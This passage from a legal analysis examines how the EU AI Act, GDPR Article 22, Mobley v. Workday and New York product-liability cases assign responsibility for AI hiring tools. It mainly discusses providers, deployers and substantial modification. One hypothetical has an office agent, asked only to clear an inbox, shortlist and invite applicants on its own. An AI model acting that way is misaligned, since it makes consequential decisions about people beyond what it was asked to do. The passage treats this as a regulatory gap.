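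A firm that has never seen the assistant's code cannot meet most of the provider's duties. If the firm did become the provider, the rule would therefore work much like a ban, and the firm would have to stop ranking applicants or buy a tool whose maker had assessed it for hiring.

### How the wrapper company described its product

The office manager changed the assistant's purpose only if that purpose did not already include hiring. The Act defines intended purpose as the use intended by the provider, not the customer, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documents.

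If the wrapper company excluded hiring in its manual, sales pages and terms of service, the office manager gave the assistant a new purpose, and the firm is the provider of the resulting hiring system.

Suppose instead that the terms of service exclude hiring, but the sales page shows a recruiter and promises to "find your best applicants in seconds". Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, just saying that high-risk uses are excluded does not help a provider whose overall presentation, examples or product positioning promote such uses. The wrapper company would have sold a high-risk system from the start, and the firm would only be a deployer.

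In the running example, the wrapper company offers a tool that scores any set of documents and doesn't mention CVs. The draft is probably stricter about this case than many vendors expect. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, in particular where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Ranking CVs is a foreseeable use of a document-scoring tool. Under the draft, the wrapper company is therefore probably the provider of a high-risk system, though it thinks of the tool as an office assistant, and the firm is a deployer even though its office manager set the tool to rank applicants.

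A court might not follow the Commission this far. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has specified, and a provider that never mentions a use has not specified it. The Act also has a separate category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose, and the draft comes close to moving foreseeable uses into the intended purpose whenever a provider has been vague. However, if only express statements counted, a company could reduce its duties by writing less about its product. The Commission's reading seems better policy than the literal one, but a wrapper company would have a respectable case against it.

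CERRE expects that a customer who deploys a general-purpose system in a high-risk area will often become its provider under Article 25, because this use is likely to change the system's purpose. If the draft is right, this reasoning applies to hiring only where the original provider had excluded hiring from that purpose.

### What the original provider still owes

If the firm becomes the provider, the wrapper company stops being the provider "of that specific AI system" but remains the provider of the same assistant for its other customers. This release matters little for a general assistant, since the wrapper company had no high-risk duties to lose. It matters much more to a company that sells a hiring tool, which is freed from all its high-risk duties for a customer's copy once that customer substantially modifies it.

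The original provider still has to cooperate closely with the new provider and give it the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a June paper for CERRE, described the extent of this duty as an open question. The July amendment answered part of that question by requiring the original provider, where relevant, to supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. Trade secrets remain protected, so there is still room for argument about how much documentation is sufficient.

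A provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A wrapper company that consistently excludes hiring therefore keeps its assistant out of the high-risk class and does not have to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. That customer would be the provider of a hiring system but would have no right under this provision to see how the system works.

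The opt-out is oddly drafted because it switches off the whole paragraph, including the original provider's release from provider status. Under a literal reading, a wrapper company that forbade use in hiring would remain a provider of the system even after the firm turned it into a hiring tool. The rest of the opt-out sentence mentions only cooperation and documentation, so lawmakers almost certainly meant to remove only the duty to help.

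Schnurr adds that it is unclear where the opt-out restriction has to appear and whether a provider must back it up with technical safeguards. A wrapper company could, for instance, make the scoring tool stop when it recognises a CV. For classifying the system, the Commission's draft requires limits that are clear, concrete and coherent across all materials, but nothing yet confirms that the same standard applies to the opt-out.

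Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information and help the provider needs, and it has no opt-out. If the firm became a provider and the assistant counted as a component of its hiring system, the firm could perhaps use Article 25(4) to demand from the wrapper company what it could not demand under Article 25(2). Schnurr finds the relationship between the two paragraphs unclear.

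Written agreements are also hard to arrange for long supply chains. CERRE gives the example of an agent that calls an outside web service, such as a search engine, while it is running. The service's operator may not know that it is supplying a high-risk system, and a firm of 40 people is unlikely to negotiate a contract with it. The only suppliers exempt from the written agreement requirement are those of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

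### Settings the provider assessed

For a product sold as a hiring tool, the main question is whether the customer has substantially modified it. Article 3(23), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*, defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed it. The product liability directive defines the term separately.

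Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after sale, changes to it and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and documented them. A hiring tool that adjusts itself to recruiters' feedback could rely on this rule as long as it stays within the documented limits. An ordinary setting that the provider foresaw in its assessment doesn't need the exception, because only unforeseen changes can be substantial modifications.

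Suppose a hiring tool has a slider for the lowest score that gets an applicant onto the shortlist. The vendor tested cut-offs between 60 and 80 and documented how each one affected women and older applicants. A customer who moves the slider from 75 to 65 is making a change the vendor foresaw, so the vendor remains the provider and is responsible for how the tool performs at 65. The customer remains a deployer, with a deployer's duties.

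Suppose the slider goes up to 95, but the vendor never tested anything above 80. A customer sets it to 95, and hardly any older applicants reach the shortlist. By changing that setting, the customer may have made a substantial modification, even though the vendor built the slider and chose its range.

The customer could reasonably reply that the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and that a vendor can hardly call a position on its own slider unforeseeable. But this argument shows only that the vendor's assessment was inadequate, not that it covered the change, which the definition seems to require. A regulator would probably look for a way to hold the vendor responsible, for example by reading "foreseen" to include everything the vendor's interface permits. Until someone settles the point, a buyer of a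 hiring tool should ask the vendor what range of each setting its assessment covers.

The consequences of a substantial modification may be milder than they first appear. Schnurr traces the concept to EU product safety law, where, roughly, a modification is substantial if it creates a new danger or more risk than the maker originally allowed for, so that the product needs extra safeguards. Under the Commission's guide to those rules, nobody has to repeat tests on aspects the modification did not affect. On that basis, a customer who changed only the cut-off could reuse much of the vendor's work, if the vendor shared it.

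### Hiring examples, clear and disputed

Schnurr's paper discusses a series of invented hiring cases. Some involve a general assistant like the firm's. Others involve a specialist tool that a retailer has bought to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, and that has a conformity assessment for that purpose.

| What happens | Who is the provider afterwards | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a CV-ranking tool on a general assistant | That company | Clear, if the assistant was not already high-risk |
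| HR staff ask a general assistant to summarise CVs | Probably no change | Disputed |
| HR staff ask it to compare candidates systematically | Possibly the employer | Disputed, but close to ranking |
| The retailer uses its applicant tool for promotions too, and adds staff data and video analysis | The retailer | Fairly clear |
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs | Open | Disputed |
| The retailer retrains the tool on recent applications | Open | Disputed |
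| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's interface | The vendor, if its assessment covered the change | Disputed otherwise |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model | The vendor | Disputed whether it needs a new assessment |
| A general assistant with agent functions starts sorting applicants by itself | Open | The rules fit badly |

The ranking tool built on an assistant is the easiest case. The company sends the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs through its programming interface, with a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company hasn't changed the assistant itself, but that is no defence, because Schnurr treats the new purpose as the trigger. The office manager did much the same through a settings page.

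A company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff, including HR, is much harder to classify. Its HR staff still screen and rank applicants by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this use is connected closely enough to hiring to make the company a provider.

The Commission's draft guidelines distinguish describing an application, for instance by converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories, from analysing it in a way that may restrict an applicant's chances. Software that displays an unaltered employment history may be outside the high-risk class. A summary is somewhere between description and analysis, because a recruiter who reads only summaries never learns what they omitted. The draft's recruitment examples do not include a general chatbot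 that summarises CVs. The prompt "Summarise these twelve CVs" is probably a request for a description, but "Summarise their strengths and weaknesses for this job" is a request for an evaluation, and a systematic comparison of candidates is hard to distinguish from an evaluation.

An exemption would also leave a gap in documentation. A provider that relies on one must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market or into service, and must register the system. If a company's staff start summarising CVs with an assistant never intended for hiring, the assistant's provider has no reason to do either. If the use is exempt, the company doesn't become a provider, so it isn't required to do so. A market surveillance authority that wanted to check the reasoning might find that nobody had written it down.

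Schnurr thinks a substantial modification of the retailer's specialist tool is likely where the HR department makes several changes together. The department starts using the tool to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records that the vendor never trained or validated it on, and adds a feature that recommends candidates from video recordings. Promotion is a separate high-risk use in Annex III, so the purpose has clearly changed. If the video feature inferred candidates' emotions, the retailer might also violate the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, and no assessment could make that lawful.

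Each smaller change could be argued either way. Using the tool for every vacancy stays within the listed recruitment use but affects a wider group of people, and a profile that works for shop assistants may work badly for accountants. Retraining on the last twelve months of applications can change how accurate the tool is for different demographic groups, even though it looks like maintenance.

Changing the scoring weights and lowering the cut-off is the clearest example of a configuration change. The retailer adds no data or functions and uses only the vendor's interface, but the change can still alter who gets an interview. Schnurr leaves the case open and suggests that the answer may depend on whether the vendor drew its initial assessment broadly enough. This is probably the right reading of the definition, though it makes the retailer's legal position depend on a document it didn't write.

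When the vendor replaces the model inside the tool, the retailer has changed nothing and can't become the provider. The dispute is about whether the vendor has to assess the tool again. A model update can also cause problems for companies that didn't make it, as Schnurr's medical example shows. A hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to set ward alarm thresholds from those scores. The first system's maker releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate. The second system, though unchanged, may now work worse because the scores it receives are distributed differently from those its maker tested it on. A retailer that feeds one vendor's scores into another vendor's shortlisting software could have the same problem.

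### Agents that start sorting applicants

In Schnurr's last hiring-related case, the provider of a general assistant adds planning, reasoning and the use of outside tools. Inside a company's systems, such an assistant may contribute to a high-risk purpose without anyone deciding to use it for that. At the kitchen-equipment firm, a clerk might ask the assistant to clear the office inbox, and it might find thirty job applications, invite the five best for interview and file the rest.

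Article 25 assumes that somebody modified the system's purpose, but the clerk wanted an empty inbox, and the office manager didn't know about it. Schnurr concludes that the rule is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. The European Commission's draft partly covers agents because it assesses a chain of linked actions as a whole, so a vendor can't split a hiring tool into harmless-looking parts. But the linked actions must still serve an intended high-risk purpose, and in the clerk's case nobody intended one.

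The draft's rule on broad marketing may do more. A wrapper company that promotes its assistant as able to handle any office task, with no limits, would be the provider of a high-risk system on that ground alone. That seems sensible here because the wrapper company could have the assistant stop and ask whenever it comes across a job application, which would protect applicants at all its customers. The firm would have to anticipate the problem before it could do anything about it.

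### Modifying the model

A different test decides when a customer becomes the provider of the general-purpose model underneath an assistant. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't address who is responsible after someone modifies or fine-tunes such a model. The Commission tried to fill the gap with guidelines in July 2025.

According to the law firm Freshfields, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Commission assumes a significant change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Companies often don't publish that figure. A modifier that can't estimate it uses a third of 10²⁵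 FLOP as the threshold for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others.

Changing a setting or a standing instruction never reaches this threshold, because it involves no training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Even fine-tuning usually falls far short. Suppose the firm fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 10,000 of its emails, each 300 tokens long, and ran through them three times. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The lower of the two fallback thresholds is more than 8,000 times as high. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accordingly expects companies that fine-tune a model to become its providers only in exceptional circumstances.

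According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its modification, such as adding the new data sources and methods to the original provider's documentation.

Staying below the compute threshold does not exempt the firm from Article 25, because the threshold concerns the model, while the high-risk rules concern the system that uses it. The firm could become the provider of a hiring system without changing the model, because of what its office manager used the assistant for. Similarly, retraining and renaming the assistant can make the firm responsible for the AI notice even if the retraining uses very little compute.

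### Too many providers or too few

Schnurr objects that a low threshold for what counts as changing a system's purpose would turn many ordinary customers into providers of high-risk systems. General-purpose systems have so many uses that some will always touch a high-risk area. Another of his examples is a university where teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then mark the students' work by hand. Requiring a conformity assessment for that would be strange. CERRE's series of papers received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold, but the objection can be judged on its merits.

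The Commission's draft exempts software that writes a job advertisement from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter, but treats it as high-risk if it works out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the job. The distinction rightly rests on the fact that the stated qualifications influence who can get the job. But an office manager who types "write an advert for a warehouse assistant" into a chatbot, and leaves in the driving licence requirement it suggests, has made a high-risk use of it without noticing. A rule that people break this easily is unlikely to change much about how they hire.

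The objection is much weaker for ranking. An applicant whom software ranks last faces the same harm whether a specialist vendor built the tool or an office manager improvised it, and the improvised tool has not been tested for bias. Here it seems right to require someone to assess the system before using it. In Mobley v. Workday, American courts have begun to address the separate question of who pays a rejected applicant.

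The opposite worry is that vendors can use these rules to shed duties. Schnurr describes the breadth of a provider's initial conformity assessment as a strategic choice, because it determines in advance who must reassess the system after a change. A vendor that assesses a narrow range of settings saves money and makes more of its customers' changes count as unforeseen. Large retailers could refuse to buy on those terms, but a firm of 40 people would probably never ask what the assessment covers.

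The cheapest strategy for companies that sell general assistants is to exclude hiring, since they lose little beyond their hiring customers. If the Commission keeps its rule that an assistant is treated as covering high-risk uses unless its documents exclude them, wrapper companies will have a strong reason to write the exclusion into every document. Employers who rank applicants anyway will become providers, with no help from the company that knows how the product works. The rule would catch vendors who market carelessly, but it wouldn't by itself increase the number of tested hiring tools. It would work better if vendors could rely on an exclusion only when they had also taken inexpensive technical steps to enforce it, such as making the scoring tool reject CVs.

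Older tools may be exempt for a different reason. According to the European Commission's draft, the Act applies to high-risk systems placed on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The draft still gives the original cut-off date of 2 August 2026. A vendor could therefore have a reason to leave an untested hiring tool unchanged, and a customer's changes to the tool may matter even more.

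Ten yearly retrainings might each be too minor to count as a substantial modification, even if the final tool differs greatly from the one the vendor assessed. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether a series of small changes has become a substantial one, though he acknowledges the extra burden. He also proposes lists of changes that do and don't qualify, modelled on the guidance that medical device makers already use for software updates.

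The Commission has to issue guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification, but Article 96 sets no deadline for either. In a footnote to the May draft, the Commission said it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that would explain in more detail when customers become providers. Neither those guidelines nor the final version of the draft on classification appears to have been published by early December 2026. Employers and vendors have about a year before the hiring duties begin.

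## Mobley v. Workday and automated rejection

The AI Act's duties for hiring tools mostly apply before a tool rejects anyone, so an applicant who thinks software has already treated her unfairly needs another law. In the leading US case, applicants are suing the company that sold the software under anti-discrimination statutes that Congress passed decades before AI screening existed.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, a personnel software supplier, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. ITPro's *The claims in the suit are false* reports that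 Workday denies the allegations.

### Workday as the employers' agent

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to support any of his theories about Workday's legal role, but it let him try again. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, who later let Ambriz v. Google continue, allowed the central part of his second complaint to go ahead. Her reasoning is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

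She started with three statutes: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (which covers race and sex, among other things), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and the Americans with Disabilities Act. Each prohibits discrimination by an "employer" and defines that word to include "any agent" of an employer. Federal appeals courts in other parts of the country had held that an outside company becomes an agent, liable in its own right, when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform. Deciding which applicants to reject or interview is such a function. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was its customers' agent because he claimed they had handed that function to its software.

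Workday objected that it was only a software vendor. Lin replied that liability depends on the function an employer delegates, not on how the recipient carries it out. In an older case, a pension administrator was liable for using mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation.

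She also worried about a gap in the law. At the hearing she described a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and doesn't tell them. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Unless the vendor counts as an agent, it seems nobody would be liable.

The degree of delegation matters because almost every employer uses some software to hire. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is an agent, because the employer made the decision. But as Mobley described it, Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of just applying the employer's criteria "in a rote way".

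Lin dismissed several other claims. Workday was not an "employment agency", because Mobley had found the jobs himself and had not alleged facts showing that Workday looked for candidates. He also had not shown that Workday meant to discriminate, since being aware of a tool's effects is not the same as intending them. His remaining federal claims were for disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a significant disadvantage, whatever the motive. Lin let these claims proceed because Mobley alleged more than 100 rejections across many industries, with Workday's platform as the common factor, and at that stage she had to assume that his allegations were true.

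*Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, suggests that the software may reject an applicant quickly simply because it is applying the employer's own minimum requirements. In that case, Workday would be in much the same position as the maker of the spreadsheet.

### Which applicants can join

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) opens it to people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, if its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application but did not recommend them. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically.

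One such feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can turn it on or off, so Workday argued that the applicants had no common policy to challenge. Lin answered that her definition already excluded anyone whose employer had the AI features off. It also excluded anyone the software had screened only on criteria the employer chose, because Workday would then be no different from a spreadsheet. So the employer's settings affect both whether an applicant can join the case and whether Workday did anything it might be liable for.

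Workday also said that it recommended nobody, apparently because its AI could not reject an applicant without some participation by the employer. Lin treated participating in a decision as broader than rejecting people automatically, so an applicant with a "low" score could belong in the collective even if a recruiter made the final decision. She told the parties to work out where to draw the line, including whether any rating below "strong" counts as a failure to recommend.

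In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to cover two features of HiredScore, which Workday bought after Mobley sued. PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit* explains that Spotlight matches candidates to a vacancy, while Fetch finds current employees or earlier applicants who might suit another job. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product with materially different scoring. According to HR Dive, Lin still ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled the HiredScore features, and gave it until 20 August to propose a timetable.

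Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the Stanford Law Review Online, adds that Workday could leave a customer off the list only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never screened candidates with them. A customer that enabled a feature was therefore listed unless Workday could show one of these things.

The court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (August 2025) set out how people join. An outside administrator checks the employers that a person applied to against Workday's list of those that used the AI features. The parties must then find out from the employers how the software rated each person. At the final stage, the applicants have to prove that it did not recommend them. Workday had estimated that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, but that figure does not account for the conditions for joining. More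 than 15,000 people had joined by November 2026.

### The employers' data

To prove disparate impact, the applicants need to know how the software rated older and younger people and what happened to them afterwards. Workday stores much of this information for its customers, but on 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand it over (CDF Labor Law, *AI Hiring Litigation*, 2026). A party to a lawsuit only has to produce what is in its possession, custody or control. Under Workday's subscription agreement, customers own their content, and the judge concluded that Workday did not have enough control over it.

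The ruling also kept Workday's internal bias tests confidential. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege covered the tests. Workday still had to produce the reports it prepares as an employer about its own workforce, but these probably contain little information about how its software rated applicants to other companies.

The applicants can still subpoena the data from employers, but they would have to do so one employer at a time, and the employers have little reason to help because their records might show that they discriminated too. So Workday may be liable for a pattern that can be seen only in its customers' records. Most customers could not see the pattern themselves, since each holds only its own applicants' data. A data ownership clause, which customers presumably want for good reasons, makes it harder for people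 outside the contract to prove their case.

The privilege ruling allows other vendors to keep bias tests out of court by having lawyers run them. That makes the tests less useful to applicants, though some vendors might not test at all if the results could be used against them. CDF Labor Law advises employers to negotiate for access to their scoring data and the results of any bias testing. A large employer might get that access, but a firm of 40 people is unlikely to.

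### California law and the pending motions

In March 2026 Lin confirmed that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination. She also dismissed claims under California's employment discrimination law because applicants from other states had not connected their claims to California, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. The applicants rewrote these claims, and on 22 June Lin let them proceed.

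Lawyers at Duane Morris summarise the June ruling (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). The applicants now alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, and that was enough, wherever they lived. Workday had also argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. Lin disagreed, citing a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an agent directly liable for what it does on the employer's behalf. Mobley therefore no longer has to identify employers that discriminated, a requirement that had defeated his first California claim, for aiding discrimination by employers.

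According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin then refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims. BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported that on 14 September the applicants asked her to certify a class action. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

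Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's filings. The company argues that it only supplies software and did not turn anyone down. Customers turn the features on and configure them, and recruiters decide whom to reject, so in its view the court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday was an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case. The applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it. Age was missing partly because the employers' records are hard to get.

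Workday also notes in its defense that the applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence, since most job applications end that way with or without AI. A better test would compare how often each employer interviewed older applicants before and after turning the feature on, but that would require data the applicants do not have.

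Workday argues that its customers' control of the settings shows that they made the decisions. Under Lin's reasoning, a customer that turns on a scoring feature also delegates part of the decision to Workday. Both can be true, because an employer that delegates hiring remains liable for it.

### Chang's case for vendor liability

Chang argues that the agency theory still holds despite recent changes in federal law and policy. In 2024 the Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision ended judicial deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment discrimination laws, had supported Mobley's agency argument, but in January 2025 it withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring. An executive order then told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Chang reasons that these changes don't undermine the theory because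 Lin relied on the word "agent" in the statutes. Congress did not define the word, and courts normally give such words their meaning in the common law, the rules judges have developed over time.

That meaning is hard to apply here, because a common-law agent acts under the control of the party it represents, and an employer cannot inspect Workday's scoring rules or supervise the software as it runs. Chang replies that the right to control is enough, even if nobody exercises it. Employers can turn features off, reconfigure them, overrule results or end the contract. But customers can do the same with almost any software, including a spreadsheet, so this kind of control does not distinguish agents from suppliers of tools.

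Chang separates hiring tools by "decisional weight", or how far the vendor's output determines who advances. A searchable database of candidates with no scoring has none, while software that rejects people before anyone reads their applications has a lot. The weight of a tool that only makes recommendations depends on how often recruiters overrule it. If they almost never do, Chang would treat its recommendations like rejections and the vendor as an agent. Applicants could support this argument with the vendor's advertising about how much time recruiters save, or with statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview.

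Chang also argues that liability would not cripple the software industry, because staffing agencies and recruiters have faced agency liability for decades and still exist, vendors of simple tools would not be liable, and vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. California's October 2025 regulations also define an agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function through an automated system. Chang sees the agreement between Lin, the California regulators and Mobley's lawyers as strong evidence that the theory is sound. The agreement is weaker evidence than Chang suggests, because the regulators finished their text after Lin's ruling and the lawyers were relying on a ruling they had won.

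The main objection to Chang's test is that it makes a vendor's legal status depend on how customers' recruiters behave, which the vendor often cannot see. The same product and settings could make the vendor an agent of one employer but not of another. This is a real drawback, but it is hard to sympathise with a vendor that promises recruiters will spend less time on applications and then cites their careful review in its defence. Applicants could instead sue the employers that chose the tool, but few employers have enough applicants to reveal a pattern of bias, while a vendor's software may have scored millions.

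Some lawyers avoid the agency question. Chang cites Kistler v. Eightfold AI, a January 2026 case in which applicants sued another hiring-software company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports and background checks. The EU's main ruling on automated scoring also came from a dispute about credit.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the controller must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express a view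 and contest the result.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it gave her the score and an outline of its method but kept secret how it weighted each factor, and argued that only its customers made decisions. In Case C-634/21, decided in December 2023, the CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

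The CJEU was worried about a gap similar to the one that troubled Lin. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how the score worked, and the lender would not be able to. Both courts addressed this by looking beyond the company that gave the final answer.

The two laws still require different proof. Mobley has to show that the software put a protected group at a disadvantage. An applicant relying on Article 22 has to show only that the employer relied heavily on the score, not that the score was biased. But she mainly gains an explanation and a human review, and proving a breach doesn't establish that she should have got the job.

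They also differ in who is responsible. SCHUFA calculated scores as part of its own business and was a controller. A wrapper company that ranks CVs on an employer's instructions is normally a processor, so the employer would probably be responsible for both the score and the rejection. The wrapper company would be more like SCHUFA if it kept a pool of scored candidates and offered them to several employers.

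### Automatic rejection at the kitchen-equipment firm

Suppose the firm receives 60 applications for a warehouse job, and the office manager sets the assistant to score them and reject everyone below 50 without showing her their CVs. In the United States, the firm would be liable for any unlawful disparate impact. With 40 employees, it exceeds the minimum size for the three federal statutes, which is 15 employees for race, sex and disability and 20 for age.

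The wrapper company would be in a similar position to Workday as Mobley describes it, because the office manager chose the cut-off but the assistant decided what made a good applicant. Unlike Workday, the wrapper company could argue that it only agreed to score documents, and an agent must agree to act for someone. That argument would be much weaker if its sales page showed a recruiter using the assistant. The model vendor is further from the decision. Chang would not treat the publisher of an openly available model as an agent, since no employer has delegated anything to it. The same probably applies to a vendor that hosts a model for the wrapper company without any agreement about hiring, but no court in the Workday case has considered this.

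If the applicants were in the EU, Article 22 would apply even without SCHUFA. The firm could hardly claim that automatic rejection was necessary, since the example of necessity in the EU data protection authorities' guidance is an employer with tens of thousands of applications, and someone could read 60 in a day. Consent is also a poor basis, because an applicant who wants the job is not really free to refuse. The firm would have to turn automatic rejection off.

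The results would be different if the office manager only told the assistant to reject anyone without a driving licence. In the United States, the wrapper company would be like the maker of the spreadsheet, because its software would be applying the firm's own rule. In the EU, the rejection would probably still be an automated decision, even though the software checked only whether applicants had a licence.

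### A reviewer who nearly always agrees

The office manager might instead turn automatic rejection off, look at the ranking, click "confirm" on each result and change one of the 60. In the United States, this would not necessarily protect the wrapper company, since Lin's orders do not require automatic rejection and Chang would ask how often recruiters overrule the software. But the wrapper company would have a better argument, and the applicants would have to find out how she had reviewed the results.

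In the EU, SCHUFA suggests that the score would still be the decision if she drew strongly on it. The data protection authorities also expect more than token involvement from a person with the authority and competence to change the result, so clicking "confirm" 59 times in five minutes would not be enough.

However, a high rate of agreement does not prove that she relied on the score. If she read every application and wrote down her own view before seeing the ranking, her view and the ranking might agree because both were right about who could do the job. If she opened only the top ten, the ranking decided the outcome for the other 50. The wrapper company could show which happened by hiding each score until the reviewer has recorded a view and by logging the order of her steps. The firm would then have much better evidence for a regulator or a court, but it would lose most of the time it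 hoped to save by ranking applicants.

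## Removed and optional safety features in product liability

Someone injured by a defective product may have a claim under product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for the harm, usually without proof that they were careless. Manufacturers often respond that the customer removed, or declined to buy, the part that would have prevented the injury. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, has considered this defense repeatedly since 1980. Its cases concern injuries from factory and farm machines, a meat grinder and a school bus, not job applicants wrongly rejected by software, but much the same dispute arises when a business turns off a safety setting.

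### The hole in the safety gate

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks when a plastic moulding machine crushed his hand in October 1971. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had covered the moulds with a safety gate, and the machine could not run while the gate was open. Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which the gate made impossible, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's plexiglass window. The machine still ran with the gate closed, but a hand could now fit through the hole.

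In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), a jury put 40 per cent of the liability on Reed-Prentice, but the Court of Appeals dismissed the claim. Chief Judge Cooke wrote that a manufacturer has to supply a product that is safe at the time of sale. If a customer later destroys a key safety feature, the manufacturer is not liable for the design, even if it could have foreseen this.

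Reed-Prentice knew that its customer, Plastic Jewel, was altering the gates on its machines, because its representatives had seen holes in the gates of Plastic Jewel's other machines. When Plastic Jewel asked for a gate that suited its work, Reed-Prentice refused to change the design. Judge Fuchsberg, dissenting, cited expert evidence that controls requiring both hands would have added $200 to the price of a $28,000 machine. He thought it negligent to sell a machine to a customer who was certain to make it dangerous.

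The court has since limited the *Robinson* rule in two ways that matter for software. The New York Court of Appeals' *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc.* (1986) concerned a forklift with a removable overhead guard. The court allowed a trial because there was evidence that the manufacturer had deliberately built the forklift to be usable without the guard. *Birriel v. F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc.*, another New York case, describes this exception as covering products made to "permit or encourage" use without a safety feature. An off switch in software fits that description much better than the hole in the window in *Robinson* does.

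In the other case, a 16-year-old lost an arm when a borrowed machine for digging post holes caught her jacket. The owner, a grape farmer, had removed a plastic safety shield after it had broken repeatedly. A new one cost $40, but he expected it to break too. The distributor relied on the defence from Robinson. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, Judge Abdus-Salaam (2014) concluded that this defence did not defeat the claim, because there was evidence that the shield was badly designed. It sometimes hit the ground in the developers' own field tests, yet nobody had tested how many knocks it would survive. The court upheld a verdict of about $8.8 million, with 30 per cent of the liability on the farmer.

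### A missing warning

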